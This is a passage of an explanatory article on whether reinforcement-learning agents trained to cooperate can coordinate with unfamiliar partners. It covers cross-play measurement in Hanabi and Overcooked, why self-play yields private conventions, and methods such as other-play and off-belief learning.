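# Do Agents Trained to Cooperate Also Cooperate with Strangers? Evidence from Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

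## What counts as cooperating with an unfamiliar partner, and how is it measured?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. It is best known for programs that beat people at Go, chess and poker, but researchers also use it to train teams, such as agents that play a cooperative card game or cook in a simulated kitchen. These teams often do very well together, but when each member is given a new teammate, the score often drops, sometimes close to zero. Whether an agent that learned to work with one partner can also work with another is now a research problem of its own.

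In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule (usually a neural network) that it uses to choose actions from what it has observed, to increase the total reward, without telling the agent which actions are right. With two agents, the designer must also decide how to reward each one. In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same reward, so their interests don't conflict. In a *mixed-motive game*, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two fishing crews both want the fish stock to survive, but each wants the bigger catch.

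"Cooperating" can therefore mean two things. *Coordination skill* is the ability to reach a good joint outcome with a partner when both want it. Two friends who keep pushing a sofa in opposite directions lack this skill. A *cooperative disposition* is a tendency to act for joint benefit across partners and situations, even when an agent would gain more by acting otherwise. A mover who knows how to carry the sofa but lets the other person take the weight lacks this disposition. Most of the tests below use common-payoff games, in which an agent never gains by acting against the joint benefit.

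### Two test games

Much of the evidence comes from two games. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the first, Hanabi, a card game for two to five players who win or lose as a team. The 50-card deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on a stack, up to a maximum of 25. The game is difficult because players see everyone's cards except their own.

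On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens and identifies every card of a chosen colour or rank in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. A played card joins its stack if it comes next in order; otherwise, the team loses one of its three lives. Under the published rules, losing the third life ends the game with a score of zero, but some researchers let the team keep its points, which matters when comparing scores.

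Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good players therefore also read meaning into the choice of hint. If a teammate uses a token to point out one red card, that card is probably playable now. Such a shared way of interpreting hints is a *convention*, a regularity that determines which of several workable joint behaviours the players follow and that works only if both follow it. The game is still used as a test environment, including in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026).

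The other game is Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the commercial video game, in which two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, move the soup to a dish and serve it, and both receive a reward of 20. A cook can step in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the trouble lies in space, timing and the division of labour. How much trouble depends on the layout:

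- In Cramped Room the cooks easily collide.
- In Asymmetric Advantages each cook is better placed for a different job.
- In Coordination Ring both travel round the same loop, and cooks who choose opposite directions block each other.
- In Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a dish alone.
- In Counter Circuit it pays to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

### Reading a cross-play table

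The usual way to train a team is *self-play*, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ is the average total reward when policy $\pi^1$ controls the first player and policy $\pi^2$ the second. Self-play searches for the pair with the highest $J$, and the self-play score is the $J$ of a pair that trained together.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that optimal policies in two-player games of pure conflict, such as chess, are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents. But in common-payoff games, where all players receive the same reward, there can be several optimal pairs of policies, and a policy from one pair may not work with a policy from another. For example, robots that learn to avoid collisions may settle on swerving left in one training run and right in another,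 and robots from different runs will then crash into each other.

*Cross-play* exposes this. Researchers run the same training several times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix chance events in training, such as the network's starting weights) and then pair agents from separate runs. The seats may differ, so Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average over both arrangements. For runs $A$ and $B$ the cross-play score is

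$$XP(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(A^1, B^2) + J(B^1, A^2)\right].$$

Suppose three runs of one algorithm produced these average Hanabi scores (the numbers are invented):

| First seat | Second seat: A | Second seat: B | Second seat: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 24 | 3 | 21 |
| **B** | 2 | 23 | 4 |
| **C** | 20 | 4 | 22 |

The average self-play score is 23, the mean of the diagonal cells, which show the scores of pairs that trained together. The average cross-play score is 9, the mean of the six other cells, which show the scores of pairs that did not. The 14-point gap is the usual measure of how much the agents depend on their training partners.

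But no pair in the table scores close to 9. A and C get 20.5 together, while B gets 2.5 with A and 4 with C. Real tables can look like this too. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) describes clusters of runs that coordinate almost perfectly among themselves and earn close to zero with everyone else. The one bad run, B, also has a large effect on the average because it appears in four of the six off-diagonal cells. For this reason, Wolski and colleagues use each run in only one off-diagonal pairing per version of the algorithm when they estimate their margin of error.

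The size of the gap also depends on the game. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents for each of the five kitchens. In Counter Circuit, the agents scored an average of 163 with their training partners and 59 with strangers. In Cramped Room, the averages were 259 and 257. Gessler and colleagues attribute the tiny gap there to the small number of high-scoring strategies, which leaves separate training runs few ways to differ.

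### Four kinds of stranger

The easiest unfamiliar partner to obtain is an agent from another training run of the same algorithm. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, consider success with such partners a minimum requirement, because agents that cannot play with those from other runs are unlikely to manage with people. But success does not show that they can play with people, because all the runs may have learned the same conventions. When Bard and colleagues trained a learning algorithm called Rainbow on Hanabi, every run learned nearly the same strategy, mostly hinting ranks to signal that the newest card was playable. They suspect that Rainbow's very short memory limits it to few strategies. Such agents could get excellent cross-play scores even if none of them could cooperate with a partner who hints differently.

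Hu and colleagues tested an existing self-play Hanabi agent that scored 23.99 with its training partner and 20.99 with agents that differed only in random seed. With 20 members of a board game club, it averaged 9.15, even though the scoring let teams keep their points after losing all three lives. The club members were not experts, which may explain part of the drop but can't explain all of it, because the same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by other-play, a method meant to discourage arbitrary conventions.

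Testing agents across seeds may also understate how much strangers differ, because two laboratories that independently program the same algorithm will differ in more than a random number. Wolski and colleagues imitated this by varying details of an other-play program, such as the number of layers and the learning-rate schedule, in a newer cooperative game called Yokai. They trained 22 versions with eight seeds each and dropped the 11 that did badly even in self-play. Strangers from the same version averaged 4.89, and strangers from different versions averaged 4.85. So for this algorithm in this game, seeds seem to be a fair substitute for separate programs, but one team wrote all the versions, and independent teams might well differ more.

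A stranger can also be an agent trained with a different algorithm. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) calls this test inter-algorithm cross-play, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lists it as a common measure, along with cross-play between agents trained with the same algorithm. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) pairs its agents with 40 partners from four self-play methods that were not designed for coordinating with strangers. Success shows that an agent can cooperate with partners its own algorithm did not produce, though different algorithms can still learn the same habit if the game has few good strategies.

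Failure with another algorithm is harder to interpret, because the partner may have caused the low score. Bard and colleagues tried to pair their trained agents with SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program. SmartBot crashed in every game because its code relied on players never making certain moves, and the agents made them.

A *human proxy* is a model trained to imitate recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues trained theirs on about 16 recorded games per kitchen using behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict a person's next action. They used half the data to build a proxy for agents to train with and the other half to build a separate proxy for testing those agents. The proxies sometimes got stuck, so Carroll and colleagues made them act at random after three timesteps in one place. In two of the five kitchens, the proxies performed well below the human average.

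Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, had far more data, with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games from an online site. Even so, cloning alone produced three-player agents that scored zero in about 71% of their games together. Further reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from the cloned policy, cut that to 0.27%. The finished two-player proxies predicted a person's exact action 63% of the time, slightly less often than the pure clones. The recorded players all drew on one family of written conventions, so an agent that does well with these proxies shows that it fits that community's style. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate validation of the proxies requires games with people.

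Success with a human partner is the measure closest to the goal of most of this research, but it doesn't show which partner did the coordinating. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep to one route to the serving hatch even when a person stood in the way, and the people learned to move. The team's score therefore partly reflects how well the person adapted to the agent. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tests with all four kinds of partner, also counts blocked movements per delivery and asks participants to rate how fluent the collaboration felt. Human trials are also expensive, and the samples are often small. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people, and Hu and colleagues recruited 20.

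### A standard set of partners

Because researchers can choose which strangers to test with, two methods can each look better on their own laboratory's test. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) aims to standardise the partners. Its toolkit first generates candidates by training players in pairs. One player receives the game's normal reward plus bonuses or penalties for particular events, which gives it a distinctive style of play. The other receives only the normal reward and learns to work with that style, becoming an approximate *best response*, the policy that scores highest with that partner. The normal reward also gives the stylised player a reason to finish the task rather than sabotage it.

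The toolkit then selects the candidates whose best responses differ most from one another. Two partners may behave differently and still call for the same behaviour from a teammate, in which case testing with both adds little. Earlier, weaker versions of the selected partners join the set to vary the level of skill. Finally, the toolkit scores the tested agent with each partner as a fraction of what is achievable:

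$$\frac{J(\text{tested agent},\ \text{partner})}{J(\text{best response to partner},\ \text{partner})}.$$

One measure divides an agent's reward by what the best response to the same partner would earn. An agent that earns 80 scores 0.8 with a clumsy partner, where the best response earns 100, but 0.4 with an expert, where the best response earns 200. The two results would count equally in a plain average of rewards.

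To check the toolkit, Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by their results with people in two Overcooked kitchens, then compared that ranking with those produced by other partners. On a scale where 1 means identical order, the toolkit's partners agreed with the human ranking at 0.90 and 1.00, human proxies at 0.90 and 0.60, and self-play agents at 0.70 and 0.10. With five methods, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.90, so the evidence that the toolkit's partners are better than human proxies is weak. The evidence against using self-play agents as test partners is stronger. A designer also has to choose by hand which events to reward, and may miss some that matter to real partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a similar protocol, with 12 held-out partners per test, each playing in both seats.

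### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Two research traditions study how agents cooperate with partners they have not met before. *Zero-shot coordination*, in the strict sense, is the problem of finding a training method that separate designers could all adopt so that their agents coordinate without having practised together. Treutlein and colleagues recommend a version in which the designers can agree on a high-level idea but cannot share seeds, parameters or code, since any of these could introduce an arbitrary agreement. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

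*Ad hoc teamwork* drops the assumption that the partner has prepared for strangers. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, define it by three conditions: the newcomer could not coordinate with its teammates in advance, it cannot change their policies, and everyone shares a common objective, though teammates may also have other goals that do not conflict with it. The newcomer usually tries to learn about its teammates as it plays. Bard and colleagues recommend showing it ten of its teammates' games beforehand.

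A small game from Hu and colleagues separates the two problems, because the best action depends on what the partner has prepared for. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, and which one varies from run to run. An ad hoc newcomer who meets such an agent can only guess among the nine, which earns about 0.11 on average. The tenth lever would earn nothing, because the partner never pulls it. Two agents prepared for strangers should both pull the tenth lever, the only one with a distinct reward, and earn 0.9.

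Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork where all rewards are identical. Treutlein and colleagues separate the two because the partner's preparation differs. Many papers use "zero-shot coordination" more loosely than either, for any first meeting without practice, including meetings with people. Under the strict definition, a game with a person or a human proxy is ad hoc teamwork, and Dizdarević and colleagues describe theirs that way.

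## Why do agents that succeed together fail with strangers?

Suppose all ten levers in Hu and colleagues' game give a reward of 1, and two players still earn nothing unless they pull the same one. A pair that trains together learns to earn 1 every time. Two players from separately trained pairs earn 0.1 on average, no better than two untrained players pulling levers at random.

### How training settles on a private convention

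Let $p_k$ be the probability that the first player pulls lever $k$, and $q_k$ the probability that the second player does. Their average reward is

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{10} p_k q_k.$$

At the start of training, every probability is close to 1/10, so $J$ is close to 0.1. The first player earns $q_k$ on average by pulling lever $k$, so its best lever is the one the second player pulls most often. Because of chance differences in the starting weights, that might be lever 4, which the second player pulls with probability 0.12. Training then makes the first player pull lever 4 more often, which makes lever 4 more rewarding for the second player, and so on until both pull it every time.

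Another pair might start with a slight lean towards lever 7 and settle on it. Since the levers are identical, each pair is equally likely to settle on any of the ten, and two pairs settle on the same one with probability $10 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{10} = \tfrac{1}{10}$.

Once a pair has settled on a lever, neither player can earn more by changing. A player that switches alone earns 0, and if both switch together, they still earn 1. Training measures only the reward earned with the training partner, so failure with strangers doesn't affect the reward being optimized.

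Training together can also lead players past a safer choice, as with the lever that paid 0.9. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give an example in which a clash costs points and the safer choice works with any partner. The rows are one player's choices, the columns are the other's, and both players receive the number where the two meet:

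$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

In self-play, a pair gets the best score, 2, by always choosing the first action or always choosing the second. When players from many such pairs meet, they score 2 half the time and −2 the other half, for an average of 0. The third action scores 1 whatever the partner does, but a pair that trains together scores higher without it.

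Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, avoid this problem because their optimal policies are interchangeable, as Treutlein and colleagues point out. Let $v$ be the result when both sides play optimally. An optimal policy for the first player guarantees at least $v$ against any opponent, and an optimal policy for the second player holds any opponent to at most $v$, so the result is exactly $v$ even if the two policies come from different training runs. No policy in the lever game offers such a guarantee, because pulling lever 4 earns 1 or 0 depending entirely on the partner. Zero-sum training also discourages predictable habits by rewarding opponents for exploiting them, whereas cooperative training reinforces them by rewarding partners for fitting in with them.

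Conventions can clash even when no information is hidden. In a task from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, four agents start in the middle of a five-by-five grid that they can all see. They earn the most when each goes to a different one of four goals, which they can do in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners and 77 with agents from other training runs.

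But self-play doesn't always produce private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play with five random seeds, and drivers from different seeds did about as well together as drivers from the same seed. The test used versions of the drivers chosen for realism as well as success, which may have made odd habits less likely.

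### The damage in Hanabi

Hanabi has far more possible conventions than the lever game has levers, since a pair can attach an extra meaning to every hint. In 2020, Hu and colleagues tested agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then among the strongest learning algorithms for the game. They trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three seeds each. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Leaving out the worst agent raised the cross-play average only to 3.02, so the low average wasn't due to one bad run.

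To see what was going wrong, Hu and colleagues recorded how often each action followed each hint over 1,000 self-play games, both for the SAD agent with the best cross-play score and for the partner it did worst with. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while the other had learned to respond to that hint by playing its second card. Both meanings work in self-play, but when the first agent gives this hint to the second, the second plays a card that nobody recommended, which may well lose the team a life, and keeps the card it was supposed to discard. Neither agent learns from the mistake, because their policies are fixed after training.

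The SAD result is now partly out of date. Forkel and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO, a standard algorithm in which each agent updates its own policy, and varied the bonus for keeping action choices random. With a small bonus, two-player teams scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. Scores fell much further in larger teams, where more separately trained players have to agree, from 24.76 to 3.57 with three players and from 24.09 to 0.32 with five. But with a larger bonus, two-player teams scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play. So self-play in Hanabi can produce incompatible conventions, but how often it does depends heavily on the training settings.

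### Situations the agent has never seen

An agent can also fail with a stranger even when both follow the same convention. Training improves a policy only in the situations that come up during training. An agent and its regular partner keep returning to the same few situations, and a stranger may lead the agent into one that never came up.

Gessler and colleagues saw this when they played Overcooked with the publicly available agents from Carroll and colleagues' project. If a person left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or repeatedly put down and pick up an onion. The agent could still have made soup on its own, without needing to agree with the person about anything.

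Researchers had suspected a problem of this kind for some time. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers write small checks for unusual cases. They put Overcooked agents in situations where the right action was obvious to a person:

- Some tests changed the state of the kitchen. For example, the agent needed a dish and one was lying on a counter.
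- Some changed the partner. A partner might insist on delivering its soup, so the agent had to get out of the way.
- Others required memory. A partner might stop moving altogether, and the agent had to notice and take over its work.

None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning program scored 86% on unusual kitchens and 95% on unusual partners, so the tests weren't unreasonably hard. Knott and colleagues had trained the agents with models of human players rather than copies of themselves, so private conventions alone don't explain the low scores. They argue that once a policy finds a good way to earn reward, training no longer encourages it to explore other situations.

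Knott and colleagues also tried starting training games from positions recorded when two people played together. This improved scores in nearly every test category. But average reward with 20 held-out partner models stayed flat or fell, depending on the training partner. Practising more situations apparently made the agents somewhat worse in the common ones.

### How much of the Overcooked gap was unfamiliar states?

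Gessler and colleagues first showed that unfamiliar states alone can cause a large drop in performance. In their Button Game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. He can always be right, whichever button Alice presses, so the two don't need a convention. But if Alice always presses the same button in training, Bob sees only two of the bulbs. Ten pairs trained by self-play did well together but failed with strangers. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was right with everyone.

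They then looked for the same problem in the original Overcooked. They had ten agents play in every pairing, saved every tenth state, and used the saved states as starting points for more self-play. They repeated this ten times during training. Each agent therefore practised in situations that strangers create, but always alongside a copy of itself. The agents received the same total amount of training as ordinary self-play agents.

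| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Self-play with added states | Cross-play with added states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states explains most of the gap, and that the original Overcooked is therefore a poor test of coordination with strangers. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring, cross-play scores doubled, but the gap shrank only from 118 points to 71. Some of the remaining gap may be due to a real clash of conventions about which way to go round the loop.

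The experiment may also be flawed because all ten agents drew their starting states from the same pool. If most of those states favoured one way of working, the agents could have developed the same habits as a result. The agents never trained with one another, which limits this effect but may not remove it.

### Kitchens that require communication

Gessler and colleagues responded by redesigning the game as *OvercookedV2*, which makes agents depend on information that only their partner has. Each agent sees only nearby squares. The kitchen has several ingredients, and a display that only one agent can see shows which recipe to make. The game picks the recipe at random, because in a game with no randomness a pair can score perfectly by memorising a sequence of moves. The team can lose 20 points for a wrong soup.

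Three types of kitchen test different ways of getting the recipe across:

- In Grounded Coordination, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the partner, at a small cost in reward. A private signal is cheaper, but a stranger won't understand it.
- In Test-Time Protocol, there is no such button, but both cooks find out whether a delivered soup was correct. They can use this to work out what each other's signals mean as they play.
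- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. One cook puts an ingredient in the pot, and the other has to infer the recipe from it.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per method in a simpler and a harder version of each type:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Self-play with added states | Cross-play with added states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
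| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | 137 | −12 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |
| Demo Cook, wide | about 180 | 40 | 192 | 60 |

Adding states helped a lot in the simple Demo Cook kitchen and much less elsewhere. In recordings of the games, ordinary self-play agents used private signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With strangers they stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup, which can push a team's score below zero. Scores varied widely between pairings, with a standard deviation of 124 points around the mean of −55, so the smaller improvements may be noise. Other-play and fictitious co-play, two methods designed for unfamiliar partners, didn't close the gap either.

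### Telling the two causes apart

An agent can score low with a stranger for several reasons, and the score alone doesn't show which one applies. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested agents in a kitchen called Cramped Room with ten partners that they had not trained with. Agents trained with a standard algorithm fell from 18.5 points with their own team to 3.0 with the strangers, and they spent 28% of the time colliding with their partner or blocked by it. The paper attributes this to rigid conventions about who moves where. But an agent could also get stuck because it had never encountered a partner standing in that spot. The agents may also have been poorly trained. If a soup earned the usual 20 points, they averaged less than one soup per game even with their own team, while the agents that Gessler and colleagues trained averaged about 13 soups in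 the same kitchen. Because poor training can lower scores, Wolski and colleagues dropped the versions that did badly in self-play.

The way Knott and colleagues sort their tests gives a useful first check, which is whether the right action depends on the partner. An agent that needs a dish should pick up the one on the counter whoever its partner is, so ignoring it is not a clash of conventions. In Hanabi, the right response to a colour hint does depend on the partner, so a mistake there may well be a clash of conventions.

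Researchers can also measure conventions directly in Hanabi. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculate how often a played card should fail if hints mean only what they literally state. Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and ranks from 2 to 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. If eight unseen cards match the hints, including one red 2 and two blue 4s, the card should fail five times in eight. When players fail less often than calculated, the partner's choice of hint must have carried extra information. The difference is the *convention gap*. A gap doesn't prove that the players share a code, because a partner who simply tends to hint playable cards also produces one.

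Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, applied this measure to a series of agents that read progressively more into hints. When the most advanced agents played a card straight after a colour hint, the expected failure rate was 41.1%, but the actual rate was 0.8%. Fukushima and Puphal then blocked certain plays to measure how much each convention added to the score. Blocking the kind of play that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points per game. Blocking random plays equally often lowered it by 0.27, so most of the loss came from disruption rather than lost meaning. Blocking the top eight kinds together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each kind separately added up to only 0.77, apparently because agents that lose one way of passing on information use another.

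A drop in score after a change of partner does not necessarily show that a convention existed, although Fukushima and Puphal also write that it does. In the Button Game, scores collapse even though the players never needed a convention. Some of the failures behind the SAD agents' score of 2.52 could likewise have come from unfamiliar states. The responses that Hu and colleagues recorded show that the agents interpreted the same hint differently, but not how many points they lost because of it.

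A more direct test would be to stop a failing game, replace the stranger with the agent's training partner, and let play continue. The problem is the stranger's behaviour if the agent recovers, and the situation itself if it doesn't. This test should work well in Overcooked, where the cooks can see the whole kitchen, but less well in Hanabi, where the training partner would inherit hints that the stranger had given or received in a different code.

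Even a perfect test might find both causes in the same game. In the four-goal task, two agents might have a clash of conventions, heading for the same goal because they learned different assignments. Every agent can see the grid, so one of the two could then walk to the empty goal. But if every training game ended with four agents on four goals, neither has practiced what to do when another agent takes its goal.

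## Can arbitrary conventions be trained away?

A self-play pair can settle on lever 4 because "lever 4" refers to the same lever for both players in every training game. If the levers were relabeled each game, differently for each player, "pull lever 4" would stop working even between partners who trained together. Several training methods use this or a related approach to remove private conventions. They have nearly closed the cross-play gap in Hanabi, but the agents can still do badly with partners who have their own conventions.

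### Shuffling the labels

Hu and colleagues called their version *other-play*. It relies on the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged. For example, a robot in a square room with its goal in the centre faces the same problem if a designer mirrors the map and swaps the "left" and "right" controls to match. More precisely, a symmetry $\phi$ relabels states, actions and observations without changing any reward or probability in the game. $\Phi$ is the set of all the game's symmetries, including the one that changes nothing.

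A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If $\pi$ pulls lever 4 and $\phi$ swaps levers 4 and 7, then $\phi(\pi)$ pulls lever 7. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-play relabels the partner at random before each game and looks for

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where every $\phi$ in $\Phi$ is equally likely.

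Take the lever game in which nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Its symmetries are all the ways of reordering the nine, while the tenth stays put because its reward sets it apart. Suppose each player pulls the tenth lever with probability $p$. When both choose among the nine, the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of them, so the two match one time in nine, whichever lever they favour. The other-play score is therefore

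$$0.9\,p^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-p)^2.$$

This is 1/9 at $p = 0$ and 0.9 at $p = 1$, and it never exceeds 0.9 in between. When Hu and colleagues ran both methods with 30 seeds, other-play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with strangers. Self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with strangers.

Why should shuffling a training partner's labels say anything about strangers? The proof needs two facts. Relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their score, because the game itself stays the same. And a fixed relabelling followed by a random one is just another random relabelling. So

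$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\,J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1\phi_2(\pi^2)) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\,J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2)).$$

The first step relabels both players by $\phi_1$, and the second replaces the combined relabelling $\phi_1\phi_2$ with a single random one. The last expression is the average score when each player independently uses a randomly relabelled version of the policy. Both players therefore use the uniform mixture of all the relabelled policies, as if two designers had chosen the same strategy without agreeing on labels.

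Hu and colleagues also argue that other-play is the best *meta-equilibrium*. A meta-equilibrium is a choice of training method for each designer in which no designer could do better by switching alone. They reason that without shared labels, a designer can't favour a policy over its relabelled versions, so every method produces a uniform mixture of this kind. Other-play finds the mixture with the highest score.

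### Other-play in Hanabi

Colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, but ranks are not, because each stack runs from 1 to 5. Before each training game, Hu and colleagues' program randomly reorders the five colours separately for each player, so a card or hint that is red to one player may be blue to the other. A code such as "a red hint means discard your first card" then fails in training, because the colour the partner sees changes from game to game.

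They added other-play to SAD, whose agents had done so badly with strangers. They also tested SAD with an auxiliary task, in which the network learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or unknown. Each version had 12 agents:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
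| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The auxiliary task alone closed more of the gap than other-play alone, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on literal information and confident predictions. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task gained another 4.4 points, but only 1.4 when the worst agent is excluded. Much of that gain therefore came from preventing one bad run.

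How well other-play works also depends on the learning algorithm used with it. When *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) combined other-play with independent PPO and all 120 reorderings of the colours, cross-play scores rose only from 4.02 to 8.61.

### Conventions that survive the shuffle

Shuffling colours rules out codes that treat one colour differently from another, but agents can still learn codes that treat all colours alike. One of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". That code works however the colours are labelled, so other-play doesn't discourage it, and agents from another training run can learn a different meaning for colour hints.

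Treutlein and colleagues showed that the problem is general. Hu and colleagues' proof implicitly assumes that only one policy gets the best other-play score. If several policies tie for the best score, separate training runs can produce different ones.

Their example has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and before the second round each sees what the other pulled. Without shared labels, they can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating the same lever or both switching to the other. If they don't match, they have to guess again. Two players who both repeat or both switch after a match average 0.5, the best possible other-play score. But if one repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch after a first-round match, and they average −0.5. In the experiments, training produced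 the two policies about equally often.

To analyse such cases, Treutlein and colleagues defined the *label-free coordination problem*. Each designer receives a copy of the game with random labels, trains a team on it, and sends one member to play with the members that the other designers send. The task is to find the training method that scores highest on average when every designer uses it. Other-play isn't always that method, as the example with two levers shows. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that such ties also explain some of the roughly 8 points that SAD with other-play still lost in Hanabi when going from self-play to cross-play.

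Treutlein and colleagues fix this by breaking ties consistently. Each designer trains several other-play policies (up to 32 in the experiments), gives each one a number, and keeps the one with the highest number. A neural network with fixed random weights computes the numbers from records of each policy's games. The program first rewrites the records so that they don't depend on labels, for example by numbering levers in the order in which players first pull them. Two designers who use the same network will then give "repeat" the same number and make the same choice. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking solves the label-free problem, and in two small games it brought cross-play scores close to the best possible.

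They still reject it as an answer to zero-shot coordination, because agreeing on a random network is as arbitrary as agreeing on lever 4. A shared preference for simple behaviour might justify "repeat", but some games offer no sensible choice. In another of their examples, an extra task for one player in the last round makes the two players distinguishable. After a failed first round, the policies with the best other-play score have one player switch levers while the other stays, but nothing in the game makes either player the natural one to switch. Choosing at random would be more sensible for both players, but it scores lower, so no optimal solution to the label-free problem includes it.

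A small change to the game can remove the tie. Muglich and colleagues describe a version with three levers. If the players pull different levers in the first round, both can move to the third. If they match, both repeat their choice, because switching would mean guessing between the other two levers. This solution is unique, and the players match 4/3 times on average over the two rounds.

### Taking hints literally

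Other-play stops agents from attaching private meanings to particular colours. Another approach is to start with agents that attach no extra meaning to anything. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, did this by separating how an agent interprets the past from what it expects in the future. The agent treats every past action as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen it, but expects everyone to play the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. For a player who has seen and done $\tau^i$, the value of the situation is

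$$V(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau).$$

Here $P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)$ is the probability of each full history $\tau$ that fits what the player knows, assuming everyone has followed $\pi_0$ so far. $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the reward still to come if everyone follows $\pi_1$.

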